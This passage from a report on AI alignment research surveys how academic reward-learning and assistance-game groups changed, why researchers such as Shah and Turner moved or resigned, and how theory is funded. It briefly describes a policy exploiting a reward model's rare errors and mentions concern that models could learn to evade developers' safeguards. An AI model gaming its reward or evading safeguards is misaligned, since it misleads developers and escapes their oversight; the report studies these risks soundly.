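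In another 2025 paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Abate and others argue that low training error in a learned reward "does not guarantee low regret". Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training examples, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. The average error is only 0.01 points, but a policy optimised against that model can learn to give this kind of answer every time, which raises the error to 10 points per answer. The mathematics concerns MDPs in general, but the warning applies directly to the reward models used to train chatbots.

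Others at Oxford besides Abate's students also work on the subject. Peter Tisnikar, an engineering postdoc, is currently researching IRL for aligning AI with human preferences, according to his university page. Brian Christian, who finished his doctorate in experimental psychology in 2026, includes reward models and RLHF among the interests on his Oxford page. He led the comparison of ten open reward models, and he calls RLHF a promising but incomplete tool for capturing human norms. The psychologists are in effect studying how people's judgements relate to what they value, a relation that Skalse's theory treats as a given function.

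Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT has moved further from the 2016 paper. The 2025 publications on the Algorithmic Alignment Group page include work on deepfake videos, the risks of models whose weights anyone can download, and unreliable tests of cultural values in language models. They also include *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, by Rachel Ma, Jingyi Qu, Andreea Bobu and Hadfield-Menell. "Open-universe" means the designer does not fix the list of possible goals in advance. The assistant writes candidate goals in ordinary language during the conversation and estimates how likely each one is, much as REVOIR does with a user's possible intents.

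The same categories apply to the Princeton, ETH Zurich and Peking groups. The table describes a group as keeping its agenda if it still works on the original problem, and as recasting it if it restates the problem for language models.

| Group | Earlier agenda | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Assistance games | Kept, with some work recast | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) |
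| Oxford | Theory of reward learning | Kept | Skalse and Abate on discounting (2025) |
| MIT | Assistance games | Recast, alongside much other work | *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) |
| Princeton | Assistance with robots | Kept | Lazarski and Fisac (2026) |
| ETH Zurich | Safe exploration | Kept | Wendl and colleagues (2026) |
| Peking University | Constrained reinforcement learning | Recast, and later applied to robots again | Dai and colleagues (2023) |

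None of the six groups has left its agenda altogether, but a single paper is enough to count as continuing. The table doesn't show how many of a group's students still work on the old problem, and at MIT the assistance-game paper is one of several papers on quite different subjects. Among the individuals, Turner most clearly left his agenda, and he had moved on from side-effect penalties before he joined a company.

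### Why people moved

The usual explanations for why researchers left universities are computing power, pay, access to the strongest models, and a change of mind about how AI would be built. Researchers' own statements best support the change of mind, along with a wish for influence.

Shah's reasons are the best documented. In 2022 he doubted assistance games mostly because they fitted badly with the way AI was developing. By 2025 he was also citing the influence of the companies' own safety teams, which he told Wiblin probably do more than anyone else to determine which technical safety measures AI systems end up with. He made both arguments after joining DeepMind, so they may partly justify a choice he had already made. But the first is consistent with his work, which moved away from assistance games and towards the problems of large models.

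Shah's opinions have also changed with the evidence since then. He gave Wiblin the example of training models on AI alignment research. Two or three years earlier, many people favoured this because it would make models better at helping with such research. Most now prefer to filter that research out, since it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade the developers' safeguards. Shah uses the example to argue against binding company commitments. It also suggests a difference between the two settings, since advice about training data can be obsolete within three years, unlike a theorem about potential shaping, which stays true when the models change.

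Turner's case shows a limit to the argument that researchers gain influence by joining companies. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes trying to stop Google from signing a contract that would allow the Pentagon any lawful use of its AI. He collected about 250 signatures from colleagues for a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to policy staff, who according to Turner never evaluated it. On 27 April 2026 the press reported that Google had signed. Under the reported terms, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner considered the restrictions meaningless and resigned.

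Turner's account gives only his side. He left out most private conversations and warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of them. Shah's claim was about technical safety, where a researcher's work can go straight into a product, whereas Turner's campaign was about a contract. Turner did not leave out of disappointment with the research. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, reports that Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

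The evidence that access to models and computing power influenced where researchers went comes more from what they did than from what they said. Google DeepMind's team could test IRL on the company's own PaLM 2, while the mostly academic group that audited trained models used much smaller open models. Arb Research's list of outputs includes Turner's work on steering Gemini, which outsiders could not have done because Google does not publish Gemini's weights. But any university could run MONA's gridworlds, and *AssistanceZero* came from Berkeley, so work on the older problems required neither resource. Both matter most to researchers who have already decided to study large language models.

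Pay probably matters too, although none of the people traced here is known to have given it as a reason, and few would do so in public. In February 2026 the University of Oxford advertised a fixed-term job close to reward learning, *Postdoctoral Researcher in Human-AI Intrinsic Reward*, at £39,424 to £47,779 a year. AI companies compete for the same skills with far larger budgets. Pay alone can't explain why Skalse went from his own company to a postdoctoral post, or why Turner gave up his job over a contract.

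The number of people employed has changed more than individual researchers' motives. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" adjust language models by optimising their output, including through RLHF. It names Dragan, Shah and Adam Gleave, a co-author of the invariance paper, among the people associated with this work. This part of the old field has become an industry. Even so, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies the review compares.

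### Funding for theory

Theorists have other sources of funding. Schmidt Sciences' page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* records his 2022 early career fellowship in its AI2050 programme, under the heading "Alignment". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside research through its Alignment Project, whose agenda sets out the kinds of theory the institute now wants.

The preference learning section of AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of that agenda, starts from the same difficulty as the work on raters who see only part of what an agent does. People cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation, but developers still need a way to reward the right behaviour. The section lists debate between AI systems, breaking a task into parts that people can judge, reward models that help people evaluate other models, and training without any human ratings. Unlike IRL and assistance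 games, none of these methods tries to infer a goal from what people do.

Several of its open questions nevertheless continue older ones:

- Training a model as it works can limit its average error, but a single mistake may be enough to cause great harm. AISI asks whether developers could apply such methods to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Safety filters and shields do this for robots.
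- It asks how an agent could decline risky tasks while its overseer still learns as much as possible. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed, which asks a person for help when its models disagree, is an answer in an idealised setting.
- It wants guarantees for agents that can run on the largest computers, in place of guarantees for ideal predictors that nobody can compute. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about such a predictor.

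A researcher trained in the older field could apply for this money with the same mathematics, but the proposal would have to be about large neural networks and language models, because the whole agenda is about them. Little in the agenda would fit a proposal to prove a new theorem about inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations.
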